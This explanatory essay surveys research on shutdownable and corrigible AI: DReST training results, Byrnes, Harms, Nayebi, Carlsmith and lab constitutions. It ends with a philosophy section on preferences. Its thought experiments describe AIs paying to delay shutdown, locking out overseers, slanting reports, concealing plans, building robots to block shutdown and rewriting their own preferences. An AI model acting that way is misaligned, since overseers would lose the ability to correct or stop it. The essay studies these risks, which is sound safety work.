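Here P(L = l) is the probability that the agent plays a game of length l, and E(C | L = l) is the average value of the coins it collects in such games. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices across lengths. With two lengths, the Neutrality score ranges from 0 to 1.

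Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the example of a grid where the best an agent can do is to collect a coin worth 2 in a short game and a coin worth 4 in a long one. If coins count the same whenever the agent collects them, three possible policies score as follows:

| Policy | Usefulness | Neutrality score | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delay the end and take the 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
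| Delay half the time and always take the best coin | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Delay half the time but always take the 2 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.75 | 1 | 2 |

In the original experiments, agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99 on Neutrality, compared with 0.20 for agents trained with an ordinary reward. They scored slightly lower on Usefulness (0.90 compared with 0.94) and learned about as quickly.

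Outside a gridworld, developers may not know m, the best possible result for each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore trained some agents without dividing by m. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 as long as one coin was worth between 0.1 and 10 times as much as the other, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

### Tests on new grids and language models

Cullen and colleagues used DReST to train neural networks, with two standard learning algorithms called PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids they had not seen before:

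| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The agents with the ordinary reward were more useful on the training grids, but the DReST agents were more useful on new ones. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

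The newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about assignments such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a better and a worse result for both a short run and a longer one. On kinds of assignment not used in training, Qwen initially gave the longer run a probability of 99.5%, and Llama gave it 78.9%. After training, both were within two percentage points of an even split and almost never picked a worse result.

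The researchers then tested whether the models would pay to delay shutdown, a choice that had not come up in training. In one of the 500 test questions, the model has to draft a speech for a mayor and can spend time on changing the odds of shutdown:

| Option | Score if shutdown comes after 60,000 steps | Score if shutdown comes after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 (60% likely) | 9 (40% likely) | 6.0 |
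| Change the odds | 3 (30% likely) | 8 (70% likely) | 6.5 |

This has the same structure as the forest AI's choice. A model that maximises its expected score changes the odds, and a neutral model leaves them alone. DReST training made both models much less likely to influence shutdown:

| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Share of questions on which influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
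|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59.4% → 0.6% |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53.0% → 0.0% |

The models did not simply become more random, which would have moved both probabilities towards 0.5. However, they fell well short of Neutrality, since a neutral agent would never choose to influence shutdown here. An agent with a 30% chance of influencing shutdown at each opportunity would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten opportunities.

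Llama may also have learned a cruder rule than intended. It became reluctant to influence shutdown even when that would have improved its score for every length, whereas Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown in those cases. In an earlier experiment, Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model the option of influencing a human overseer to raise its expected reward. Models with ordinary training took this option 91% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained with DReST.

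These tests differ greatly from the conditions in which a capable agent would work. The questions stated every score and probability and labelled the options, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each label. A working agent would have to notice for itself that one of its actions affects when it shuts down.

Biyani and colleagues, including Thornley, found that when models fail to stop in the middle of computing tasks, they often do so without choosing anything that looks like resistance. On two sets of benchmark tasks, only 17% and 29% of the failures were explicit refusals or requests to postpone. In most of the others, the model just issued its next command. They did not test models trained with DReST, so it is unknown whether that training would prevent such failures.

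### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents give up longer and better runs. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent has time to collect both coins only in the longer game. A neutral agent presses the button half the time, and would do the same even if the longer game offered a thousand coins.

Thorstad compares this agent to a person who decides not to pay taxes because they would be better off keeping the money whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning is mistaken because it ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

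Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, in which someone has to decide whether to pay for protection against a smashed windscreen. Comparing options column by column is a mistake only if the agent cares which column it ends up in. The taxpayer does care, since they would rather be free without the money than in jail with it, but a POST-agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one.

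This defends the agent's consistency, but the people who use the agent may still care a great deal how long it runs. An example of Thornley's own shows how much they could lose. An agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can work or steal today, and will earn another $100 tomorrow if it is still running:

| Option | Gain if shutdown comes tonight | Gain if shutdown comes tomorrow | Expected gain |
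|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (1% likely) | $101 (99% likely) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (99% likely) | $102 (1% likely) | $3 |

The neutral agent steals because it gets a dollar more in each column, and this costs the user $97 on average. Thornley accepts this recklessness, but replies that neutral agents will also let people shut them down and retrain them. If the agent learns to place no value on stolen money, Work becomes the better option in both columns. Developers would have to get POST right on the first attempt, but could then correct the agent's other preferences as often as needed.

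That reply works only for mistakes that people can find and correct. If an AI managing a forest started a reckless burn, it would let the rangers switch it off, but the fire would keep spreading.

The size of Thorstad's "safety tax", the performance that developers give up for safety, depends on the setting. In a gridworld where the game can have two lengths, a neutral agent plays the longer game half the time, so it collects on average at least half as many coins as an agent that always plays the longer one. Outside the gridworld, delaying shutdown usually takes some effort or resources, and a neutral agent would not spend even a trivial amount of either to get a longer and far better run. But it would not spend them to hasten its shutdown either, and its overseers can leave it switched on for as long as they find it useful. The loss is therefore greatest when the agent knows that a longer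 run would be valuable and its overseers do not, because the agent has no reason of its own to spend effort on telling them.

Thorstad thinks developers should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting this drawback. If developers can make an AI that reliably honours urgent requests to stop, POST brings the drawback but adds little safety. It is mainly useful if they wrongly believe they have made such an AI.

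### Obstacles other than shutdown

An agent that didn't care how long it lasted might walk in front of a car. Thornley avoids this by defining the length of a run by when the shutdown signal arrives. If a car hits a robot before the signal arrives, the run continues, but the robot achieves nothing. Suppose a robot expects the signal after four steps. If it crosses the road at once, it has an even chance of completing four steps of work or none, an average of two. If it waits one step for the traffic to clear, it is certain to complete three, so it waits.

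Under the same definition, an agent has a reason to overcome people who obstruct it without shutting it down. If the rangers park a truck across the forest AI's access road, they make its run worse but no shorter. A neutral AI might therefore spend resources to move the truck, or hide its plans so that nobody blocks the road.

Thornley expects neutral agents to misbehave openly, because concealment takes resources and they will not spend them to avoid shutdown. Overseers can then notice the misbehavior and switch the agents off. But an agent could still benefit from concealing its plan if overseers would respond to an open one by obstructing the agent without switching it off. They would have little reason to do that with a single robot, but they might with an AI that runs an electricity network, because they could not safely switch that AI off at short notice.

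A neutral agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an AI to make new agents is to copy itself, and exact copies would be neutral too. To make capable agents that aren't neutral, the AI would probably have to set up a training process, which people could watch for.

A neutral agent can also have reason to arrange resistance to shutdown in advance. In Thornley's example, an agent is about to learn whether it could earn $3 or nothing on its last day. It can build a robot that will block an early shutdown only if the agent learns it could earn the $3. The robot doesn't increase what the agent earns in any particular run, but it makes a larger share of the long runs profitable. This raises average earnings in long runs from $2.50 to $3.33, while the average in short runs stays at $2. A neutral agent would therefore build the robot if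 it were free. If it cost $1, the averages would fall to $2.33 and $1, and an agent that weighted both lengths equally would not build it. Thornley argues that such arrangements will usually be costly, and that the cheapest ones will usually be easy to notice.

### Whether the gaps would last

An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid money pumps by sticking to its plans, so the threat of money pumps gives it no reason to fill those gaps. Thornley adds that a deployed agent with Neutrality+ has complete preferences among the options it faces, because under each option it could be shut down at any time. The gaps matter in training, where the agent learns through them to ignore the probability of shutdown.

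But neutral agents also violate the independence axiom, for the same reason that they might build the robot, and agents that violate it are vulnerable to money pumps. Thornley concedes that an agent might rewrite its own preferences to protect itself and become willing to resist shutdown. He replies that this would probably take a lot of effort and resources, that people could make it take more, and that a neutral agent would do it in the way that takes the least, which is likely to be visible. This reply is less reassuring when the agent's job is to train AI systems, since it would already have the tools.

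Later training could also remove the gaps. In Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds, every agent trained with the ordinary reward learned to choose one run length almost every time. If a company trained a model with DReST and then rewarded it in the ordinary way for long projects, the model might learn to prefer long runs again. Thornley and colleagues point out that developers can apply the DReST factor to any reward, so a company could keep using it throughout training. The company would have to give the model a clear way to affect the length of its runs and let it attempt each task many times.

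The language model tests measured the effects of DReST alone, with no ordinary training afterward. Cullen and colleagues also acknowledge that making an agent robustly satisfy POST could be as hard as giving it the right goals, in which case POST would be a poor backstop. They expect the former to be easier because POST is simple and run lengths are easy to observe. They plan to test this by comparing how well POST and alternative conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.

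## Agents that care about how things are done and who decides

A neutral agent lets people switch it off because it has no preference about how long it runs. Byrnes suggests building an agent that wants people to stay in charge. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he argues that this wish cannot be an outcome preference, because the agent has to want people to remain in control throughout. If a forest AI cares only that the rangers have control in the end, it may lock them out and return control later. Its other preferences give it a reason to do so if it manages the forest better alone.

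People care both about how things turn out and about what happens along the way. Byrnes thinks an AI could too, so he does not rule out giving it preferences about the future.

### Scoring plans for results and for control

Byrnes gives the example of an AI that makes paperclips. It scores each plan on how well it fits two concepts, that there will eventually be lots of paperclips and that the humans will remain in control. It then combines the scores, by a weighted average or a more complicated rule, and picks the plan that does best. Byrnes compares this to how people think about going to a football game, which includes the journey, the match and what follows.

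For the forest AI, the scores out of ten might look like this, with both averages giving equal weight to the forest and to control:

| Plan | Forest in year fifty | Rangers end up in control | Rangers remain in control | Average using "end up" | Average using "remain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise the rangers, who approve every burn | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Slant the reports so that they approve what the AI wants | 8 | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 6 |
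| Lock them out and return control in year forty-nine | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The AI locks the rangers out if it cares about who ends up in control. If it cares about who remains in control, it advises them, provided the forest has between 20% and about 69% of the total weight. With more weight on the forest, it locks them out anyway, and with less, it does nothing.

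The result also depends on capping scores at ten points. If locking the rangers out could score 100 for a vastly larger forest, the AI would do it whenever the forest carried more than about 9% of the weight. Designers could guard against this by having the AI reject any plan that scores below, say, 8 for control before it compares the rest.

The control score also gives the AI a reason to keep its preference for human control. If the AI planned to rewrite itself, or to build a successor that ignores the rangers, the plan would score badly. Byrnes acknowledges that the AI could still do such things by accident.

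A preference about the whole course of events can still justify taking control temporarily. Suppose the rangers are about to hand the forest to a contractor whose AI would lock them out permanently. The forest AI could prevent this by overriding the rangers for one afternoon. It might rank fifty years with one afternoon of disobedience above fifty years with the rangers locked out, because the rangers would have more control overall.

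Carlsmith's proposal in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* avoids this problem because it applies to the AI's present action. The AI rejects any action that doesn't follow its instructions, even if obeying now means that it will obey less often later, for instance because people will shut it down. Similarly, a person who refuses to lie will not tell one lie today to avoid telling five tomorrow. Such an AI can still plan far ahead. If the rangers tell it to keep the trees standing for fifty years, making a fifty-year plan is part of following the instruction.

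### Whether the preference for human control would last

One commenter told Byrnes that his sketch was too abstract to assess, and wanted a simple simulated environment in which Byrnes had written "the humans remain in control" as a mathematical function. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked on corrigibility longer and in more detail without success, so the commenter assumed that most of the difficulty remained.

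This is a fair criticism of a proposal that Byrnes calls stripped-down. Carey and Everitt's definition of human control supplies some of the missing mathematics, but it depends on what is truly good for the human, which nobody can calculate. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, published a formula for how much power people have to get what they want. He later withdrew it because he found that an agent maximising it could have a reason to make the world terrible by almost everyone's standards. A proposal stated only in words could contain an equally serious mistake without anyone noticing.

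The concept of control might also break down in unfamiliar situations. If the rangers approve every burn within a second because the AI has always been right, it is unclear whether they are still in control. Byrnes expects an AI to learn the concept as people do, from books and videos, and to notice when ideas usually associated with it no longer occur together, as when the rangers give approval without thinking. The AI could then rate the plan lower or ask the rangers what they want. Byrnes calls this an important, hard and open problem, and says he would not bet his life that "the humans remain in control" is exactly the right concept. He suggests combining it with others, such as being helpful or behaving as the programmers intended.

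Another objection is that an AI that reflects on its preferences will end up keeping only those about outcomes. The forest AI may notice that it loses trees every year by deferring to the rangers, come to see their control as an obstacle, and look for ways around it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes considers this objection probably wrong, or at least overstated, though he is a little uncertain. He thinks it mistakes the preference for human control for a rule that the AI follows grudgingly. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be one, and does not search for loopholes in friendship. An AI that sincerely wants the rangers to decide would likewise use its intelligence to keep them in charge.

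Carlsmith also doubts that the pursuit of coherence would remove such preferences. An agent that refuses to lie need not have circular preferences at any moment. Its utility function changes over time, since today it cares about not lying today and tomorrow it will care about not lying tomorrow. This may put the agent at a disadvantage, but Carlsmith doubts that it is a large one. He says that someone who wants to succeed in life usually gains more from going to the gym than from becoming immune to money pumps.

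But Carlsmith thinks pursuing a result conflicts with respecting limits on how to get it. An AI that is forbidden to break the law will find it harder to make money, and the better it is at finding ways to make money, the more loopholes it will find in that rule. Byrnes's answer works only if the AI's preference covers what people care about. The forest AI might want the rangers to sign every order but see nothing wrong with slanting the reports they rely on.

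Byrnes is pessimistic about whether developers can create a sincere preference of this kind. He expects future AI to learn mainly by trial and error from a reward signal. If the reward depends only on what the AI visibly does, an AI that avoids getting caught can earn the same reward as one that avoids doing bad things. Byrnes thinks the human brain produces kindness with a different sort of reward, but nobody yet knows how to write one for an AI. He thinks an AI could have lasting preferences about both outcomes and human control, but that without a conceptual breakthrough developers will probably build one that is indifferent to people.

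Competition could have the same effect as reflection, since an AI that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. Byrnes accepts this, but in 2025 he added that he expects a single AI to become powerful enough to prevent any rivals, and that it could do so without caring only about outcomes. That is little comfort to anyone who hopes no AI will gain that much power. If several AIs keep competing, those that care about human control will remain at a disadvantage.

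Byrnes strongly expects superintelligent AI to have preferences about the distant future, because the best way to achieve something ambitious is to want it to happen. He therefore does not think developers can avoid the problem by building AIs without such preferences. Carlsmith would keep them to a minimum. Companies will want AIs that pursue results over several years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build one that cares about the whole future of the universe. Much useful work, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, may not need long-term goals.

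### Deference as the only goal

Harms thinks that combining deference with other goals, as Byrnes does, is a mistake. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he argued that a goal such as curing cancer gives an AI reasons to resist shutdown, which work against its corrigibility. He would train an AI to have no goal except corrigibility.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding aim is to give its "principal", the person or group it answers to, the power to guide, correct and control it. The AI is useful because it follows instructions. If the principal tells it to maximise a company's profits, it asks over what period and by what methods, and makes sure the principal can change or cancel the goal at any time.

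An AI that wanted its principal to have as much power as possible in the long run might disobey an order now to give the principal more power later. Potham and Harms try to rule this out in the training examples they have written. In one, the principal asks for drawings of cats. The AI reasons that giving orders is part of the principal's power to correct it, so disobeying even once would reduce that power.

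Other examples show how little room this leaves for ethics. Potham and Harms count it as a failure if the AI refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, or if it gives unexpired cans to a food bank after the principal has told it to throw everything away. If the rangers ordered a forest AI of this kind to burn the last colony of a rare beetle, it would warn them that the loss would be permanent, check that they meant it, and then burn the colony.

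In return, Harms hopes for a design that tolerates mistakes in training. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of ethics has a reason to resist correcting it, whereas a mostly corrigible AI should want its principal to find and fix its remaining flaws, so it might become more corrigible over time. Potham and Harms present this as a hypothesis. Harms also told Wiblin that current training rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources, which would push them away from corrigibility.

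There is hardly any evidence on which effect would be stronger. Potham and Harms propose training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to see whether corrigibility persists as models grow. They would also test whether a model drops its earlier instructions when its principal gives conflicting new ones. At the time of the interview, essentially no one had run experiments on the proposal. Harms himself called it extremely dangerous and said that slowing AI development would be much wiser. In *AI corrigibility debate*, Jeremy Gillen doubts that trying it would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early enough attempt.

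If an AI has no values of its own, how well it behaves depends on the people it obeys, its principals. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal*, a summary of Harms's proposal, sets aside who those people should be and treats corrigibility as a way to gain time to work out a longer-term plan. Potham and Harms want principals to be trained and certified, and want technical limits that block certain harmful actions no matter who orders them. Such limits would have to come from outside the AI's motives, because an AI that refused orders because of its own values would no longer have corrigibility as its only goal.

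### Deference ranked above everything else

An AI could instead have several goals, with deference ranked so high that the others never outweigh it. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five separate scores and adds them up using weights that are far enough apart to keep them in order. The table lists the scores, with one possible set of weights for a task whose result is worth between −10 and 10:

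| What earns the score | Range of the score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a human's approval before acting | −1 to 1 | 43 |
| Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 | 23 |
| Saying only true things | −1 to 1 | 22 |
| Having little effect on what remains possible afterwards | −1 to 0 | 21 |
| Doing the task well | −10 to 10 | 1 |

An AI that acts without waiting scores −1 instead of 1 on the first row, which lowers its total by 2 × 43 = 86 points. It could gain at most 2 × 22 + 21 + 20 = 85 points from the last three rows, and nothing from the second, because waiting already leaves the switch alone. So it always waits, however good the action looks. It also has no reason to switch itself off unasked, since that scores −1 on the first row too.

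The weights can be ordinary numbers because Nayebi limits how much the task can be worth. In the example from Benavoli and colleagues, saving enough groves outweighed any finite bonus for obedience. Here, saving groves can earn at most 10 points, however many are saved.

Nayebi proves that, in a game where it makes one decision, this AI waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and otherwise does its task as well as possible. It asks before every action, which carries no penalty in the game but would overwhelm rangers supervising hundreds of drones. Nayebi extends the result to longer games and to AIs that create other AIs, but there the proof only sets an upper limit on the chance that the AI breaks one of the rules.

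The guarantee also weakens if the AI has to learn the scores from data. Even in the one-decision game with the weights above, if learning and planning add a combined error of 0.1 points, we can guarantee only that the AI fails no more than about 23% of the time. Weights that are further apart give a better guarantee.

Nayebi also proves that a corrigible AI can still do harm, and that an AI can do good without being corrigible. For example, if the rangers approve harmful burns, a perfectly deferential AI carries them out. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume conditions much like Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution.

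### Values of the AI's own, limited by deference

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes an AI with its own ethical values. Anthropic asks Claude to generally put being "broadly safe" ahead of those values, which mainly means not undermining people's legitimate efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current stage of its development. Claude may object to an instruction, and may refuse to take part in something it thinks is seriously wrong. But it should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown to get its way. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh its priorities together, whereas in Nayebi's design higher priorities automatically override lower ones.

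OpenAI puts more emphasis on what people ask for. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the company's public guidelines for model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value.

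A forest AI that followed Anthropic's approach could refuse to burn the beetles, but it would not stop the rangers from lighting the fire themselves or retraining it to comply. Its refusal would limit what the rangers could use it for, but they would still be in charge of the forest and the AI.

Anthropic regards good values and deference as backups for each other. If training fails to give Claude good values, people can still correct it, and if training fails to make it deferential, it may still treat people decently. Harms expects the two to interfere with each other. He told Wiblin that any preference about the world, even a good one, would become distorted as an AI improved itself and eventually give it a reason to take over. Researchers could test this by training similar models with and without ethical values and comparing how strongly they resist correction, but Harms knew of no such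 work.

### Why an AI with good values should still defer

If an AI's values really are good, its deference will sometimes prevent it from doing good. The main argument for accepting this loss is that nobody can yet check an AI's values well enough to rely on them. Suppose the results of deferring and not deferring are worth the following:

| | AI acts on its own judgement | AI defers |
|---|---|---|
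| Its values are good | 10 | 9 |
| Its values are bad | −100 | −1 |

With these numbers, deferring is better unless people can be more than 99% sure that the AI's values are good.

It would be hard to reach that level of confidence. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, lists four things that people would have to be sure of:

- The moral rules they chose are correct.
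- The training method reliably instils those rules.
- The AI applies them correctly to particular cases.
- The AI makes good approximations where it can't apply them directly.

If the four are independent and people are 95% sure of each, they can be only about 81% sure of all four. Deferring is then worth about 7 on average, and acting alone about −10.

The AI might be much more certain, but an AI with bad values could be just as certain, and the rangers cannot tell the two apart from the outside. If good AIs resisted correction whenever they felt sure of themselves, people would have no safe way to correct bad ones.

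D'Alessandro adds that people can usually reverse a safety measure but not a catastrophe such as human extinction. If the rangers wrongly switch off a good AI, they can switch it on again. He also argues that there may be no true moral principles for an AI to follow, in which case people would still have practical reasons to protect their future.

A common complaint is that deference makes an AI easy to corrupt. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to a critic who thought safety researchers would be alarmed whatever Claude did. If it resisted retraining, they would call it dangerous, and if it didn't, they would warn that anyone who controlled its training could turn it evil. The essay answers that researchers had warned about the first danger for almost a decade, but that the second is also real.

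The numbers above apply only if the overseers mean well. If there is a 10% chance that they would use a deferential AI to cause a catastrophe worth −100, the value of deferring falls from about 7 to about −4. This is still better than −10, but the choice of overseers becomes nearly as important as the AI's values. The argument therefore supports deference only to people whom others can hold to account, and only for as long as nobody can verify an AI's values.

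### Rules and virtues

An AI may care a lot about how it acts without caring who decides. D'Alessandro examines AIs that follow deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are right or wrong for reasons that don't mainly depend on their consequences. He argues that some popular versions could lead an AI to threaten humanity, even though such theories look safe because many of them include strong duties not to harm people.

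Many deontologists think the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit of the same size. D'Alessandro shows how an AI could reason from this to a dangerous conclusion:

1. Anyone who creates a person helps to cause all the pains and pleasures of that person's life.
2. Causing pain is a harm, and harm is permissible only if the benefits are far greater.
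3. In a typical life, the pleasures are not far greater than the pains.
4. So it is wrong to create people.

An AI that accepted this might simply refuse to help anyone have children. But some deontologists also think that people should act now to avoid committing worse wrongs later. The AI might expect its owners to use it, or a later version of it, to help settle other galaxies and create 10²³ or more new beings. If it wanted to minimise its own future wrongs, it might conclude that painlessly killing the ten billion or so people now alive was the lesser evil.

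This AI would have to follow a moral theory to its conclusion without the common sense that leads people to reject the theory instead. D'Alessandro doesn't estimate how likely that is, but his example shows that Carlsmith is right to focus on present actions. An AI that considers only whether its present action kills anyone will not kill people now in order to kill fewer later.

Designers also cannot make a moral theory safe just by adding absolute prohibitions. A forest AI that is forbidden to take any risk of killing someone can do almost nothing, like the AI that might refuse to drive. If it is allowed to take risks below one in a thousand, it can work normally, but when every option exceeds that limit, the rule gives it no reason to prefer an option that endangers one hiker to one that endangers a town.

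*Aligning to Virtues* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed rule tends to be too strict in some situations and too lax in others, and that something harmless for one AI to do may be very harmful if a million AIs do it. It also argues that AIs that pursue outcomes will compete for power with people who disagree with them, and that people will fight for control of obedient AIs. It proposes giving AIs virtues that most people would also like politicians to have, such as integrity, kindness and dutifulness. An honest AI would make sure that the rangers had understood it, while an AI with a rule against lying might still mislead them with true statements.

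Some commenters replied that people agree on the names of virtues but not on what those virtues require. Dutifulness, for example, could serve the best or the worst causes. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want an honest and fair AI that didn't think hard about consequences to run the agency responsible for air safety. Someone answered that a superintelligent AI that cared only about preventing plane crashes would destroy all the planes and kill everyone able to build more.

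Virtues can also make an AI harder to correct. *Aligning to Virtues* argues that a virtuous AI might be hard to misuse, because it could keep its values even when someone tries to train it to do harm. But an AI that has learned a slightly wrong version of kindness could resist retraining in the same way. The essay acknowledges that virtues leave an AI more room for judgement, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked.

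An AI might avoid this conflict if accepting correction were one of its virtues. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* describes values in which the means and the end are the same, such as promoting peace peacefully or promoting corrigibility corrigibly. A forest AI that promoted corrigibility corrigibly could not seize the forest to hand it back, because seizing it would not be corrigible.

Developers may not need to instil such values perfectly. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but sometimes differs from it elsewhere. If the AI pursued schmonesty as a long-term goal for the whole world, even a small difference could be disastrous. But if schmonesty only stops the AI from deceiving people, it needs to match honesty only in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Programs that recognise cats in photographs are similarly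 useful, even though they make mistakes on trick images that would not fool a person.

Carlsmith himself worries that an AI will find a harmful plan that breaks none of its rules and is consistent with all of its virtues. If it has thousands of ways to take control, a motive that excludes lying still leaves those that involve no lies. He also thinks that absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake, so the motive needs a limited weight, which is as difficult to set as the forest AI's scores. The AI locks the rangers out if it gives human control too little weight, and does nothing useful if it gives it too much. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to restrict what an AI can do as well as what it wants. For example, if the rangers kept the only keys to the control room, they would depend less on the AI's reluctance to lock them out.

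## Whether an agent's wishes about the rest of the world have moral weight

Most people want some things that have nothing to do with their own lives. Someone may want a war on another continent to end, or a beetle to survive in a forest they will never visit. Such preferences can be coherent, but that doesn't settle whether fulfilling them is good for the person who has them, or whether anyone else should take them into account. Philosophers and economists have mostly discussed these questions with people in mind, but their arguments apply to any agent that wants things.

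### Wanting things to be so

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like. A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, and seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose experiences from a large library two years at a time, coming out briefly to make each new choice. While inside, they believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

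If people cared only about how their lives feel, they should plug into Nozick's imagined experience machine, which would give them any experience they wanted. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. He suggested that people want to do certain things, be a certain sort of person, and be in contact with a reality that nobody made up. In 1989, he asked what parents want for their children. Few would wish a child a happy life in which friends only pretended to admire the child's work and a seemingly faithful partner had secret affairs, even if the child never found out.

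Nozick also mentions a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result that its user would have produced. An agent with preferences only over outcomes would not object to using it, since the world would end up the same. Nozick suspects that people would still object, because they want to live their lives themselves. If he is right, people have preferences about how outcomes are produced as well as about the outcomes themselves.

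The economist John Harsanyi used similar examples to argue that utility cannot simply measure happiness. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he writes that people want money, success and respect "in actual fact", even if they could never tell the illusion from the real thing. He adds that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want to make the children happy, and any pleasure of their own is secondary.

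A common reply to Nozick is that people refuse the machine because they dislike giving up the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. In a version that The Chronicle of Higher Education retells, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses turns up on a Saturday morning and apologises for a mix-up. Your whole life so far has been a computer program, and he can unplug you if you like. De Brigard varied what his participants, who were all students, learned about their real lives:

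| What participants learned about their real life | Stayed in the machine | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| They were a rich artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| They were a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |

If nearly everyone valued reality far above pleasant experience, we would expect many more people to have left. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life, who find meaning in simulated experiences.

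Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, likewise concludes that an irrational preference for things to stay the same best explains why people refuse Nozick's experience machine. In his surveys, removing distracting details from the story changed the share of people who chose the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what would be best for a stranger and rewriting the story so that neither option was the status quo each changed it by another 12 points, for a total of 40.

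These experiments weaken Nozick's evidence, but they don't show that people care only about experience. De Brigard's participants would have lost everyone they knew by leaving, so some may have chosen to stay out of attachment to particular people. Among those who learned nothing about their real lives, just over half chose to leave a familiar life with no promise of a more pleasant one, even though a bias towards the status quo would have led them to stay in the machine.

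The experiments also concern what people want for themselves or for someone whose life they are choosing. A person could be happy to spend the rest of their life in the machine and still want the war outside to end.

### The stranger on the train

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will fade. In an appendix to the book, *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the stranger has an apparently fatal disease and later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, points out that the appendix doesn't mention the train, though philosophers usually combine the two stories.

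It is easy to run together three claims about the traveller's wish:

- The wish makes sense.
- The traveller benefits when it comes true.
- The wish gives other people a reason to help the stranger.

There is little reason to doubt that the wish makes sense. The traveller can rank a world in which the stranger recovers above one in which she dies, even if he doesn't expect to learn which happened and can't do anything about it. Parfit notes that the Pythagoreans wanted the square root of two to be a rational number, which not even an omnipotent god could have arranged.

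Whether the traveller benefits is more doubtful. According to what Parfit calls the Unrestricted Theory, a person's life goes better whenever any of their desires is fulfilled, so the stranger's recovery is good for the traveller. Parfit finds this implausible. He compares it with the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. The theories give different answers when something happens that the person never learns about:

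| What the person wanted | What happens | Unrestricted Theory | Success Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's recovery | She recovers | Life goes better | No difference |
| An exile wants his children's lives to go well | An avalanche kills one of them | Life goes worse | No difference |
| An exile wants to have been a good parent | His children's lives go badly because of how he raised them | Life goes worse | Life goes worse |
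| Venice's survival | A flood destroys it after the person's death | Life goes worse | No difference |
| Venice's survival, after working for it for fifty years | A flood destroys it after the person's death | Life goes worse | Life goes worse |

Heathwood objects that the Success Theory excludes too much. Many fans want their team to win as strongly as they want anything for themselves, and a victory seems good for them, even though the desire is about the team. Under the theory, people can also extend their interests by working for a cause, so a flood in Venice harms someone who has spent decades trying to save the city but not someone who merely loves it. It is hard to say how much work is enough, though a single five-euro donation to a restoration fund is too little.

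Suppose that a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally, one of whom is the stranger from the train. If the traveller's wish gave the doctor a reason to act, the stranger should get the drug because she once had a sympathetic listener. That seems unfair to the other patient. Their illness gives the doctor a strong reason to treat either of them. If the doctor had promised the traveller to treat the stranger, the promise might add a reason, but the wish alone does not seem to.

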